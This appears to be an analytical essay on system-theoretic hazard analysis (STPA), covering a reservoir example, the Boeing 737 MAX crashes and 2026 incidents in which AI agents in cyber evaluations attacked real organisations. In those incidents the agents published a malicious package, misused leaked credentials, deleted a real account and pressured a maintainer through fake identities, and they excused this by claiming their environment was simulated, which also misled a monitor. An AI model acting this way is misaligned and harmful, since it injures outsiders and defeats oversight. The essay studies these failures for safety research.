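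Engineers who test each part against its requirements will not find what the requirements leave out, so Leveson's point holds even if, as a critic could reply, the requirements themselves failed.

### The control loop

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. The basic unit is a feedback loop. A **controller**, either a person or a machine, sends **control actions** to a **controlled process** and receives **feedback** about it. The controller keeps a **process model**, its beliefs about the current state of the process, and uses a control algorithm to choose the next action. A system is safe if its controls keep it within set limits.

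At the reservoir, the software is the controller, opening the gates is a control action, the lake is the controlled process and the gauge provides feedback. A diagram by Thomas (2024) describes the Mars lander in the same way. The false touchdown signal is the feedback, and it produces a process model in which the craft is on the ground. The lander then shut down its engines, which would have been the right action if that model had been correct.

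All three sources of harm can be located in the control loop. A misspecified goal is a fault in the control algorithm or in the limits it enforces, and a wrong world model is a faulty process model. The operator is another controller who supervises the software and needs accurate beliefs about both the lake and the software. For example, a pilot with mode confusion has a wrong process model of the autopilot.

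Looking only for the three sources can miss other problems in the loop. Feedback can arrive late or not at all, and two controllers can give the same process conflicting commands. Managers and regulators are controllers too, since they set budgets, staffing and rules, and rely on reports to learn whether these work. Leveson argues that faults at this level deserve the most attention because they contribute to many different accidents. Before the 2005 explosion at the Texas City oil refinery, for example, the company had put off maintenance, and its managers discouraged staff from reporting safety problems.

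### STPA at the reservoir

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) uses this loop to look for hazards before an accident. It has four steps.

The analysts first list losses, which are outcomes that people want to avoid, and hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. At the dam, the losses might be deaths in the valley and a town without water. The hazards would be a lake too full to absorb a storm, a river carrying more water than its banks can hold, and a lake too low to supply the town. The analysts then reverse each hazard to get a limit, such as "the lake must always have room for the next storm".

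Next, they draw the control structure. The software commands the gates and receives readings from the gauge and a forecasting service. A duty engineer approves large releases, the water company sets the engineer's shifts and rules, and a regulator inspects the company.

In the third step, the analyst identifies how each control action could be unsafe. STPA provides four possibilities, which the table shows for opening the gates.

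| How the action becomes unsafe | Example at the dam |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take it | The gates stay shut when the lake is nearly full and a storm is coming |
| The controller takes it when it is dangerous | The gates open when the river below is already about to flood |
| The timing or order is wrong | The gates open before the sirens have warned people downstream |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The gates close before the lake has enough room |

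In the final step, the analysts look for loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might happen. The gates could stay shut because the AI's goal gives too little weight to flood damage, a gauge is stuck or an engineer rejects good advice. These are the familiar sources of harm, but analysts using STPA also examine delays.

Suppose a storm becomes predictable 18 hours before it arrives. The forecasting service updates every 6 hours, the engineer has 3 hours to approve a release, the downstream warning takes 2 hours and lowering the lake takes 10. If the storm becomes predictable just after an update, these add up to 21 hours, and the valley floods even though every part met its specification and the software had the right goal.

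The flaw could stay hidden for years. If the engineer usually answers within half an hour, the total delay exceeds 18 hours only when the wait for the update is longer than 5.5 hours, which happens in about one storm in twelve. When a flood follows an answer that was slow but within the permitted time, investigators may blame the engineer. Updating the forecast every 2 hours would cut the longest possible delay to 17 hours and remove the problem.

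### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, are the best-known recent case for the system view. The software involved followed a fixed rule written by engineers and used no machine learning.

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing wanted the plane to handle like its predecessors, so it added a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the wing met the air at too steep an angle, MCAS turned the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

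MCAS originally worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the tail at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS took its angle reading from only one of the plane's two sensors. If the pilots countered it with their trim switches, it waited five seconds and acted again if the reading was still high.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement as a familiar fault and respond within about four seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

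Commercial pressure limited what airline pilots learned. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if regulators required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who decided on training did not know that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived them. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), Boeing also argued to regulators that MCAS's success on a military tanker was enough to show it was safe, although the MAX version differed in important ways.

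On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Bali fitted a Lion Air MAX with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, but the crew cut power to the motor that moves the tail and landed safely in Jakarta. Their report did not mention cutting the power. The next morning, the same plane took off as Flight 610 with another crew. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the captain kept countering it. Soon after the captain handed control to the first officer, the plane dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

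Boeing then told airlines how to respond to the fault. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed just after take-off. The crew cut power to the tail motor, but the plane was flying so fast that they couldn't adjust the tail by hand. After they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

The FAA kept the MAX grounded for 20 months. The redesigned MCAS compares readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. Pilots now train for it in a simulator.

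### Was it the goal, the sensor or the pilots?

One explanation for the accidents is that MCAS had the wrong objective. Its goal was to lower the angle reading, a proxy for keeping the plane from stalling, and it did not account for the plane's height or for pilots repeatedly pulling the other way. Boeing's target of avoiding simulator training was also a poor proxy for safe flying. But this explanation leaves out why the angle reading was wrong. With a correct reading, MCAS would not have pushed the nose down on either flight.

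The world-model view attributes the crash to MCAS wrongly registering the nose as dangerously high, an error that comparing the two sensors would have exposed. However, the crew from Bali landed a plane with the same faulty sensor, so the false reading alone was not enough to cause a crash. The view also does not explain why Boeing gave one sensor so much control over the tail.

Some evidence also supports the operator view. The crew from Bali showed that pilots could stop MCAS, Lion Air's mechanics fitted a faulty sensor, and the Ethiopian crew left the engines at take-off power. The NTSB later complained that Ethiopia's final report gave too little attention to the crew's performance. But the pilots on the Lion Air flight that crashed had to diagnose a fault caused by a program missing from their manual, while several alarms sounded. The Ethiopian crew cut power to the electric trim motor,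 as Boeing had advised, and still could not save the plane.

In the system view, these weaknesses reinforced each other. Boeing expected pilots to react quickly to an unwanted MCAS movement, so it gave the movement a hazard rating that did not require a closer analysis of failures. With that rating, relying on a single sensor seemed acceptable. Special training seemed unnecessary because the fault was supposed to look familiar to pilots. Each decision depended on an assumption about another part of the system, and the assumption about the pilots was wrong.

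A sensor gave false readings on both flights, so this was not an accident in which every part worked. It supports the weaker claim that a single broken part caused a disaster only because of how Boeing had arranged the others.

### STPA and AI

In 2025 and 2026, several studies applied STPA to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, examined an AI agent doing research inside an AI company, with the theft of company secrets as the main loss. One hazard was that staff might delay a shutdown because they were under pressure to finish a project and lacked the authority to insist on it. Another was that a command to clear the agent's memory might fail without anyone knowing, because nothing checked the result. Mylius found that an earlier outline of a safety argument for the same scenario had not addressed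 some of these factors. However, the outline was not meant to be complete, and Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found them.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to model a typical AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. They identified six losses and eight hazards, including safeguards too weak for the model they are supposed to contain. Using STPA, they found that stop commands can arrive too late because a warning waits in a queue or the company takes too long to decide. Their public sources included a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, whereas the PocketOS agent needed nine seconds.

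They also used two related methods. With the first, they looked for gaps in published safety policies and found a named authority that could expand an AI system's use but none that could restrict it. With the second, they looked for harm from ordinary variations in work, and suggested that staff might loosen several safeguards at once, for the same reasons, until a problem could pass through all of them. The researchers had no internal data to show whether any of this happens. They rejected older methods on principle and did not test them on the same case.

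In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts to help safety staff find AI-related faults in each part of a control loop. They tried the prompts on an example in which an intelligence agency uses AI agents to monitor chats.

STPA can also produce rules that software enforces. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. In one example, the agent moves a work meeting and tells the user's colleagues that it is making room for an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease. The paper turns this hazard into a rule that blocks private details from emails unless the user agrees. In a formal model of the agent and its tools, an automatic search found leaks without the rules and none with them. The search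 covered only sequences of limited length, and the result depends on private information being labelled correctly.

An AI system that carries out STPA can itself be a hazard. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool, and its list of hazards includes unlogged model calls and reports emailed with unresolved errors.

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) had to adapt STPA for reinforcement learning in *RL-STPA* because a trained neural network has no separate commands to put on a diagram. They divided a simulated drone's delivery flight into stages and tested each under harder conditions. When the drone had to fly around a tree, its success rate fell as the wind rose.

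| Wind speed (m/s) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe in conditions close to its training, with winds up to 4.5 m/s. This seems too generous, because even in calm air the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than their 0.25-metre safety limit allowed. The tests were also small. If the 95% figure comes from 20 flights, as the figures for calm air and 9 m/s do, a drone that fails one time in five would still score 95% or better about 7% of the time. The researchers ran no other hazard analysis, and an ordinary wind test might have found the same weakness. They added wind to the training but have not reported whether it helped.

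Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios those methods found and more, at lower cost. They created and promote the method, so independent tests would be more convincing. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) compares methods directly on AI, describing three analyses of text-to-image development with STPA and three with an older method that lists how each part can fail. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours, so time need not prevent more comparisons of this kind.

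### How far can the system view go?

One objection to STPA is that it gives no probabilities. The dam's owners may have money for only one of two improvements, faster forecasts or a second gauge, and they can't tell from a list of scenarios which would prevent more floods. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their hazards because they lack the data.

Defenders of STPA answer that probability estimates are often falsely precise. Leveson and Thomas cite a Boeing 787 battery that its manufacturer expected to vent hot gas once in 10 million flight hours. Two malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. This is a good reason to distrust a number based on wrong assumptions, but owners still have to choose what to fix. They could use STPA to find scenarios, then estimate probabilities for those with good data, such as storms and broken gauges.

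The results also depend on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other people working from the same documents would probably draw a different control structure and find different hazards. An analyst who believed that pilots respond in four seconds could have put that assumption into an STPA of MCAS and missed the danger. STPA makes such assumptions easier to see, but someone still has to challenge them. Kroll and colleagues, who favour the method, warn that the more detailed an analysis is, the more easily people may mistake it for proof of safety.

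General-purpose agents are harder to analyze because they may act outside the control structure on the diagram. Doshi and colleagues limit their method to agents with narrow tasks, since it is difficult to state exact safety requirements for an agent that can do almost anything. Barrett and colleagues leave out systems with several AI agents and those with no single controller. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026), the software engineer Lorin Hochstein discusses an incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents used previously unknown security flaws to get past internal protections and finish their work, a route that would not appear on a diagram of only the permitted ones.

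This only partly weakens STPA, because some limits don't depend on predicting how an agent will cause harm. If the live database has a backup that no agent has credentials to access, the company can recover from many kinds of deletion. But a capable agent may find a way around this protection that the designers did not imagine.

Hochstein also expects incidents in which agents try to repair a failing computer system, make it worse and keep trying while people struggle to stop them. Such an incident would resemble the last minutes of Flight 610, when two controllers gave one process opposing commands. STPA is well suited to finding this kind of conflict in advance, even when nobody can predict exactly what the agent will do.

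The last objection is the moral one that if everyone contributed to an accident, nobody may seem responsible, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The MAX case lends this some support. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, but US prosecutors charged only one person over the crashes, a Boeing technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

Kroll and colleagues reply that organisations with good safety records share the work of safety widely but make clear who takes each decision. STPA can help make this clear before an accident, because every control action on the diagram needs a controller. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents they studied named no person or team for four important tasks, including reporting incidents and pausing or restricting an AI system. AI companies may have assigned these tasks privately, but outsiders cannot tell whom to hold responsible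 if nobody does them.

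## Can a wrong goal be told apart from a wrong belief?

After an accident, the people responsible for a system have to decide what to repair. If a dam's controller gave too little weight to flood damage in the valley, it needs a new objective. If its storm forecast was too low, it needs a better forecast. If the controller were conventional software, engineers could look for the wrong figure in its files. A neural network has no line that reads "flood damage: 100", so investigators often have to infer the fault from what the system did.

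### What choices reveal

The reservoir controller weighs the value of the water against the storm's probability multiplied by the flood damage. If the value of the water changes from week to week, an observer would notice that a faulty controller releases water worth less than 5 and holds water worth more. That threshold fits a probability of 0.05 and damage of 100, but it fits 0.005 and 1,000 or 0.5 and 10 equally well. Watching more decisions would let the observer estimate the product more precisely, but would not reveal either factor.

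Choices between bets could separate a wrong goal from a wrong belief. If the controller could buy a ticket that pays 1 when a storm comes, it would pay up to 0.05 if it put the chance of a storm at 0.05, and only 0.005 if it put the chance at 0.005. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage used choices between such bets to define a person's probabilities. The method works only if the prize is worth the same to the controller in a storm as in dry weather. It also requires the controller to place bets, which dam controllers don't do.

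In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann divide an agent into a reward, which is what it wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes any false beliefs and bad habits. They prove that many pairs of reward and planner fit any given behaviour. A controller that held back its water before a flood may have wanted to protect the valley and misjudged the storm. It may also have wanted only to do exactly what it did and planned perfectly, or wanted to do anything else and always picked the worst action for its goal.

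Scientists often prefer the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails here because the absurd pairs are among the simplest. Adding "and that is what it wants" to a description of the behaviour takes hardly any more information, whereas a true account of an agent's wishes and errors may be long. This holds even if an investigator knows what the agent would do in every possible situation. Experiments therefore help only when combined with an assumption that does not come from the behaviour, such as that a new weather forecast changes what the controller expects but not what it wants.

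### Correcting one error at a time

With that assumption, an investigator can correct the belief and see whether the act changes. The table applies this test to four faulty controllers. As before, the correct figures are 1,000 for the damage and 0.05 for the probability, and the controller releases water when damage times probability exceeds 10.

| Fault | Damage × probability | Belief corrected | Goal corrected |
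|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 100 × 0.05 = 5, holds | 5, still holds | 50, releases |
| Wrong belief | 1,000 × 0.005 = 5, holds | 50, releases | 5, still holds |
| Both, large errors | 100 × 0.005 = 0.5, holds | 5, still holds | 5, still holds |
| Both, small errors | 400 × 0.02 = 8, holds | 20, releases | 20, releases |

The test identifies the fault when there is only one. If the goal and the belief are both wrong and both errors are large, the controller holds its water even after the investigator corrects either one. Neither correction alone would have prevented the flood, so an investigator who tests the errors separately clears both, although nothing else was wrong. When both errors are small, correcting either one would have prevented the flood, so each looks like the whole cause.

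The same difficulty arises in legal cases where two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. One solution is to correct all the errors and then put them back one at a time. In a controller with no other errors, either of the large errors is enough to keep the gates shut, but neither of the small ones is.

The correction also has to change the belief. If an engineer sends a new forecast and the controller goes on using the old one, the gates will stay shut and the engineer may wrongly blame the objective. Investigators usually check whether a language model's belief has changed by asking the model, so the test depends on its answers being honest. A belief that depends on the goal also complicates the test, as it would in a controller that had learned to expect dry weather because dry weather let it keep the lake full.

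### Two explanations for the same break-ins

A series of incidents in 2026 gave investigators an unusual chance to apply this test to AI agents. In July, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, and described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth.

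The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find secret information hidden on another machine. Anthropic told the model in its prompts that it had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as is standard in such tests.

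The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. To reach its fictional target, the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all owned by security companies that scan new packages. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the database of the company that owned it.

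In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. On this account, a mistake by staff at two companies gave the models a false picture of their surroundings, and the models then did what the exercise required. Anthropic suggested that the models' false belief was "arguably" reasonable.

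By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said. It now blamed two faults in the models as well as the misconfiguration. One was biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm. Biased reasoning is a fault in how a system forms its beliefs, while recklessness is a fault in how much it cares about the consequences.

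Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal other than solving its exercise. If their goal was wrong, it gave too little weight to harm, as a flood price of 100 does.

### Could Mythos 5 recognise the real internet?

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic first checked whether the model could tell real systems from simulated ones. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output from the incident separately and asked which kind of system it came from. The copies judged 79% of the outputs real. During the incident, the model clearly treated the outputs as real only about 1% of the time. It described them as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and did not raise the question in 27%.

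The comparison is not quite fair, because Anthropic asked the copies the question directly, while the original model had to think of it and had read a prompt stating that it was offline. Suppose the prompt made the original 99% sure that it was in a simulation, and each piece of evidence was four times as likely on the real internet. One piece would raise the probability that the internet was real from 1% to only about 4%, so it would be sensible to dismiss it. But the model took nearly 1,900 actions, and six independent pieces would raise the probability to about 98%.

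Evidence can't accumulate this way for a model that believes it is in a perfect copy of the internet, because a perfect copy would produce the same evidence as the real one. Mythos 5 seems to have reasoned like this. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. But building a copy of the whole internet for a test would be extravagant, and the model never systematically checked whether it was in one.

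The order of events also counts against an innocent mistake. Anthropic paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. The figure fell to about 15% by the 250th action and was close to zero when the model published the package more than 1,000 actions later. The model's stated belief shifted in the direction that suited its plan, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown over that time.

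The model's working record was condensed into a summary twice. After the second time, acknowledgement jumped back to about 40%, apparently because something in the accumulated record had been sustaining the belief.

### What happened when Anthropic changed the evidence

Anthropic then tried to correct the belief by **resampling**, which means restarting a model from a point in a recorded run, often with edited evidence, to see whether its behaviour changes. Accident investigators can't do this with people, so they couldn't rerun the Tempe safety driver's evening without the phone.

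Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to the plan, adding details to the preceding output that made the internet look more clearly real. The share of restarts in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, the same as without the added details. In a few cases it wrote that the target looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and that it would proceed anyway.

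In another version, Anthropic added one line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model never continued with its original method of publishing the package, but in 22% of restarts it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Both results fit a single rule like the dam's, so we can't conclude from the first that the model's beliefs made no difference, or from the second that they made all the difference. Suppose the model goes ahead whenever the probability that its target is real, multiplied by the harm it assigns to attacking a real target, is less than the value of finishing the task, which we set at 1. A model that counts the harm as 15 and thinks the target is 5% likely to be real will go ahead, because 0.05 × 15 = 0.75. So will a model that counts the harm as only 1.5 and thinks the target is 50% likely to be real, because 0.5 × 1.5 is also 0.75.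 Both would write that the target might be real, and both would stop if a plain statement made them certain that it was, even though the first model is mostly wrong about the world and the second mostly has the wrong goal.

The experiments can still put an upper limit on how much the model cared about harm to outsiders. When Anthropic asked it at one point how likely its target was to be real, it answered 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the estimate to between 1% and 2%. Under the same rule, a model that proceeds at 5% counts harm to outsiders as less than 20 times the value of solving an exercise, and one that proceeds at 1% counts it as less than 100 times. Most people would think either limit far too low for breaking into a stranger's systems, so the model can still be called reckless even if its belief was sincere. This calculation assumes that the model weighs harms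 and benefits consistently, which it may not.

One experiment suggests that a model can misbehave without having a wrong goal or a wrong belief in the usual sense. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model read, it stopped 90% of the time. When the model had taken one turn of its own since the reminder, it stopped 55% of the time, and after three turns, 40%. Neither a belief about the rules nor a concern for other people should fade that fast. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues with whatever it has been doing. This can produce the same behaviour as a wrong goal or a wrong belief.

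### A model that knew its target was real

Claude Opus 4.7 had a different false belief, that a real company was its target. Its task was to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After failing for most of the run, it came across a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that instead, downloading users' data and deleting an account. The same company was mistaken for the target in three other runs of the exercise.

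The model's reasoning openly described the website and its users as real. The model answered yes 89% of the time when Anthropic asked whether the company was real, and 75% of the time when asked whether the model had authorisation. It assumed the company had agreed to take part because it could reach the site from the exercise and the names matched.

Anthropic tested whether evidence about permission made a large difference and evidence that the company was real made none, as we would expect if that account is right.

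| Change to the record | Only read pages or data | Tried to alter, scan or get past the site's controls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| Registration record of a long-established business | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| Notice on the site that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

In the clearest result of the investigation, correcting a belief about permission changed the behaviour. The percentages suggest about 48 restarts per condition. If so, a result of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%.

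The model still bears some blame despite this result. It questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of restarts, yet when Anthropic asked who had granted permission, it conceded every time that nobody had, so it had the information it needed and did not use it. A contractor who demolishes the wrong house because the street names are similar has made a factual mistake, but a person who cared enough about the outcome would have checked.

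The operators contributed more to this incident than to the others, because Irregular had given its fictional company a name that matched a real website and nobody had told the model which systems were off limits. Anthropic wrote in July that a prompt defining the scope would probably have kept Claude from reaching the internet at all.

### The model that stopped

The third incident involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working. The model searched for the target, reached the internet and spent a long time testing whether what it had found was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica and attacked a neighbouring system. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

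In July, Anthropic took this as an encouraging sign that newer models behave better. Resampling made it look more like luck. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100. If the runs that continued past ten actions would never have stopped, the chance would stay near 5.5%. Anthropic doesn't know which estimate is closer to the truth.

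The model's belief about whether the situation was real clearly affected its behaviour. When Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one, the model never backed off. When Anthropic inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning saying the situation was real, it backed off every time. But the model had also misread the evidence in a convenient direction. A separate copy judged 66% of the evidence from the model's period of testing to be real, while the model itself had labelled 31% as real. When asked about this afterwards, the model admitted at least some bias in every answer, which Mythos 5 rarely did.

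Another restart suggests that the way people had set up the task contributed to the model's behavior. Anthropic added an instruction that the model could end the exercise, without penalty, if it had a valid reason to think the environment had failed. When restarted with this instruction from the point where it discovered that its target was gone, the model gave up within four turns every time. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the run going, and the model went on to break into an outside system. If a model would have stopped when able to, its behavior is weak evidence that it was determined to pursue a wrong goal.

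### An incident without the misconfiguration

The false statement about internet access is an obvious possible cause of Mythos 5's behaviour. Nobody can tell from the PyPI incident alone how much it mattered, but a second incident allows a comparison. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave models internet access in a cybersecurity exercise. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and halted the runs within about an hour.

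According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions came from nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

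In this case, Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that GitHub, which hosts the project, was probably "genuinely real", according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. But it still concluded that the developers it was targeting were part of the test. In the PyPI incident, the model had declared the whole internet fake. The attack went ahead in both cases even though the false beliefs differed, which makes it harder to blame the behaviour on one false statement in a prompt.

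The two exercises also differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison. AISI itself made mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, and the instructions did not forbid deceiving people. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI's August report did not establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

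In October, AISI published experiments on that question in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and put Mythos 5 back into it. They found that the model often attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for deciding that its targets were simulated.

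In the replays described in The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall.

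Anthropic's single plain sentence had stopped Mythos 5, so the two sets of results seem to conflict. The position of the correction may explain some of the difference. Anthropic put its sentence in the most recent output, where its reminders had worked best, whereas AISI put the facts in a summary of earlier events. One correction was also about a machine and the other about a person. Until someone tries both corrections in both places, "telling the model the truth" is too vague a test for anyone to say whether Mythos 5 passes it.

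AISI also found that the model sometimes gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated, but never for thinking they were real. A model that was simply confused should make some mistakes in each direction. One-sided errors fit the idea that the model was looking for a justification to continue. They would also fit a model that strongly and sincerely expected to be in a simulation, because it too would accept weak arguments for what it already believed.

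Mythos 5 was an extreme case. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Since all four started from the same record, the evidence they had cannot explain the difference. However, Järviniemi and colleagues found similar inconsistencies in models from other companies.

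### How the belief got there

A model that strongly expects to be in a simulation most likely learned to expect this in training. Models do much of their training on mock websites and artificial tasks, where they are right to conclude that nothing is real. Anthropic thinks this may have biased its models towards that conclusion whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by claiming that its surroundings were simulated. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card. Its belief about its surroundings was correct, but it had also learned, or failed to unlearn, that such acts are acceptable in a simulation.

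That inference combines a belief with a value, and correcting the belief would not change the value. A model that behaves well only when it is sure its situation is real will do harm whenever it is wrong about this.

Anthropic had tried a remedy in one of two versions of Mythos 5 that it trained. For the first version, it used some exercises in which the task was impossible for a legitimate reason and the model earned a reward only for accepting this. It left these exercises out of the second version's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. Anthropic released the second version, which staff found more usable, but now considers that decision a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training an earlier version of the model with a wider set of such exercises. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared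 with about 4.1 for the released model.

So changing what training rewarded also changed how the model read evidence. This supports the suspicion that the false belief came at least partly from the drive to finish. It does not prove it, because the same exercises may have taught the model that real obstacles exist, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause. If training had directly rewarded milder forms of biased reasoning, they should have become more common as training went on, but they did not.

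The incidents were misalignment under Shah and colleagues' definition only if Mythos 5 knew that it was causing harm its developer did not intend. Otherwise, they count as mistakes. AISI (2026) instead defines alignment by conduct, as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including respecting its limits. An investigator using that definition can call the incidents alignment failures without deciding what the model believed, but must still work out whether the repair should start with the objective, the evidence or the prompt.

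### How far to trust the evidence

All of these findings depend on methods that can mislead. Self-reports are the most familiar of these methods and the least stable. Mythos 5's answers changed with the wording of the question. It acknowledged possible harm about twice as often (27% against 13%) when Anthropic described its answer as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or cut back its actions only 7% of the time. At least some of those answers can't have been honest reports of a fixed belief, but the answers alone are not enough to tell which.

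A model can also be too quick to judge that bad behaviour was deliberate. The discussion of *why did my model do that*, a forum post on diagnosing models' misbehaviour, gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 graded its own transcripts and wrongly concluded that nobody would believe it had merely been confused.

Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity for beliefs that its words might not reveal. One of its tools turns this activity into sentences. Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19%) the tool produced a sentence indicating that the environment was real. The tool sometimes produces false statements, so this is weaker evidence than it would be from a reliable tool. When it describes the model as "building a justification", it may only be describing the text, because the model was writing out an argument. Anthropic treats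 these results as weak support for its other findings. It adds that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

Other language models did most of the scoring, and Anthropic's staff could not check every score. An overly strict grader will inflate every percentage, but it should do so about equally in two versions of the same experiment, so the rise from 11% to 88% is more reliable than either figure alone. Some comparisons are still weak. When Anthropic asked the model after a restart whether its actions might affect real people, adding signs that the situation was real raised the rate of acknowledgement only from 10% to 17%, and the margins of error overlapped.

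Written reasoning can mislead automatic graders as well as people. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because references to a simulation in the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the actions as having no real stakes. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Resampling also has weaknesses. A restarted model may continue earlier misconduct simply because its record is full of it. The edits may look artificial, and in longer restarts another model has to make up the outside world's replies. Starting afresh in a simulated exercise avoids the earlier record, but the model may recognize that the exercise is fake. In 150 such runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded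 that at least part of the situation was fake. An experiment with a real target, which the model had every reason to know was real, would settle the matter, but no laboratory can run it safely.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This is sensible because a model can produce that excuse without believing it. However, some models will look worse in obviously artificial tests than they would be in real use.

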